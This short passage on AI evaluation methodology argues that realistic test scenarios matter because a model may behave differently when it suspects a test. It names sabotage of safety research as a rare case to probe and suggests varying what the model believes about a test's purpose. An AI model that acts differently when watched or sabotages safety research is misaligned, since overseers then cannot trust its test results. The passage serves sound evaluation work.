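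Making a scenario look realistic to people is useful mainly because the model is then more likely to act as it would in a real case. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use measures this directly, but it isn't possible for situations that have rarely or never occurred, such as an opportunity to sabotage safety research. For those situations, testers can at least vary what the model believes about the purpose of the test. If its choices change, testers can't assume the original result holds in real use, however realistic people rated the scenario.
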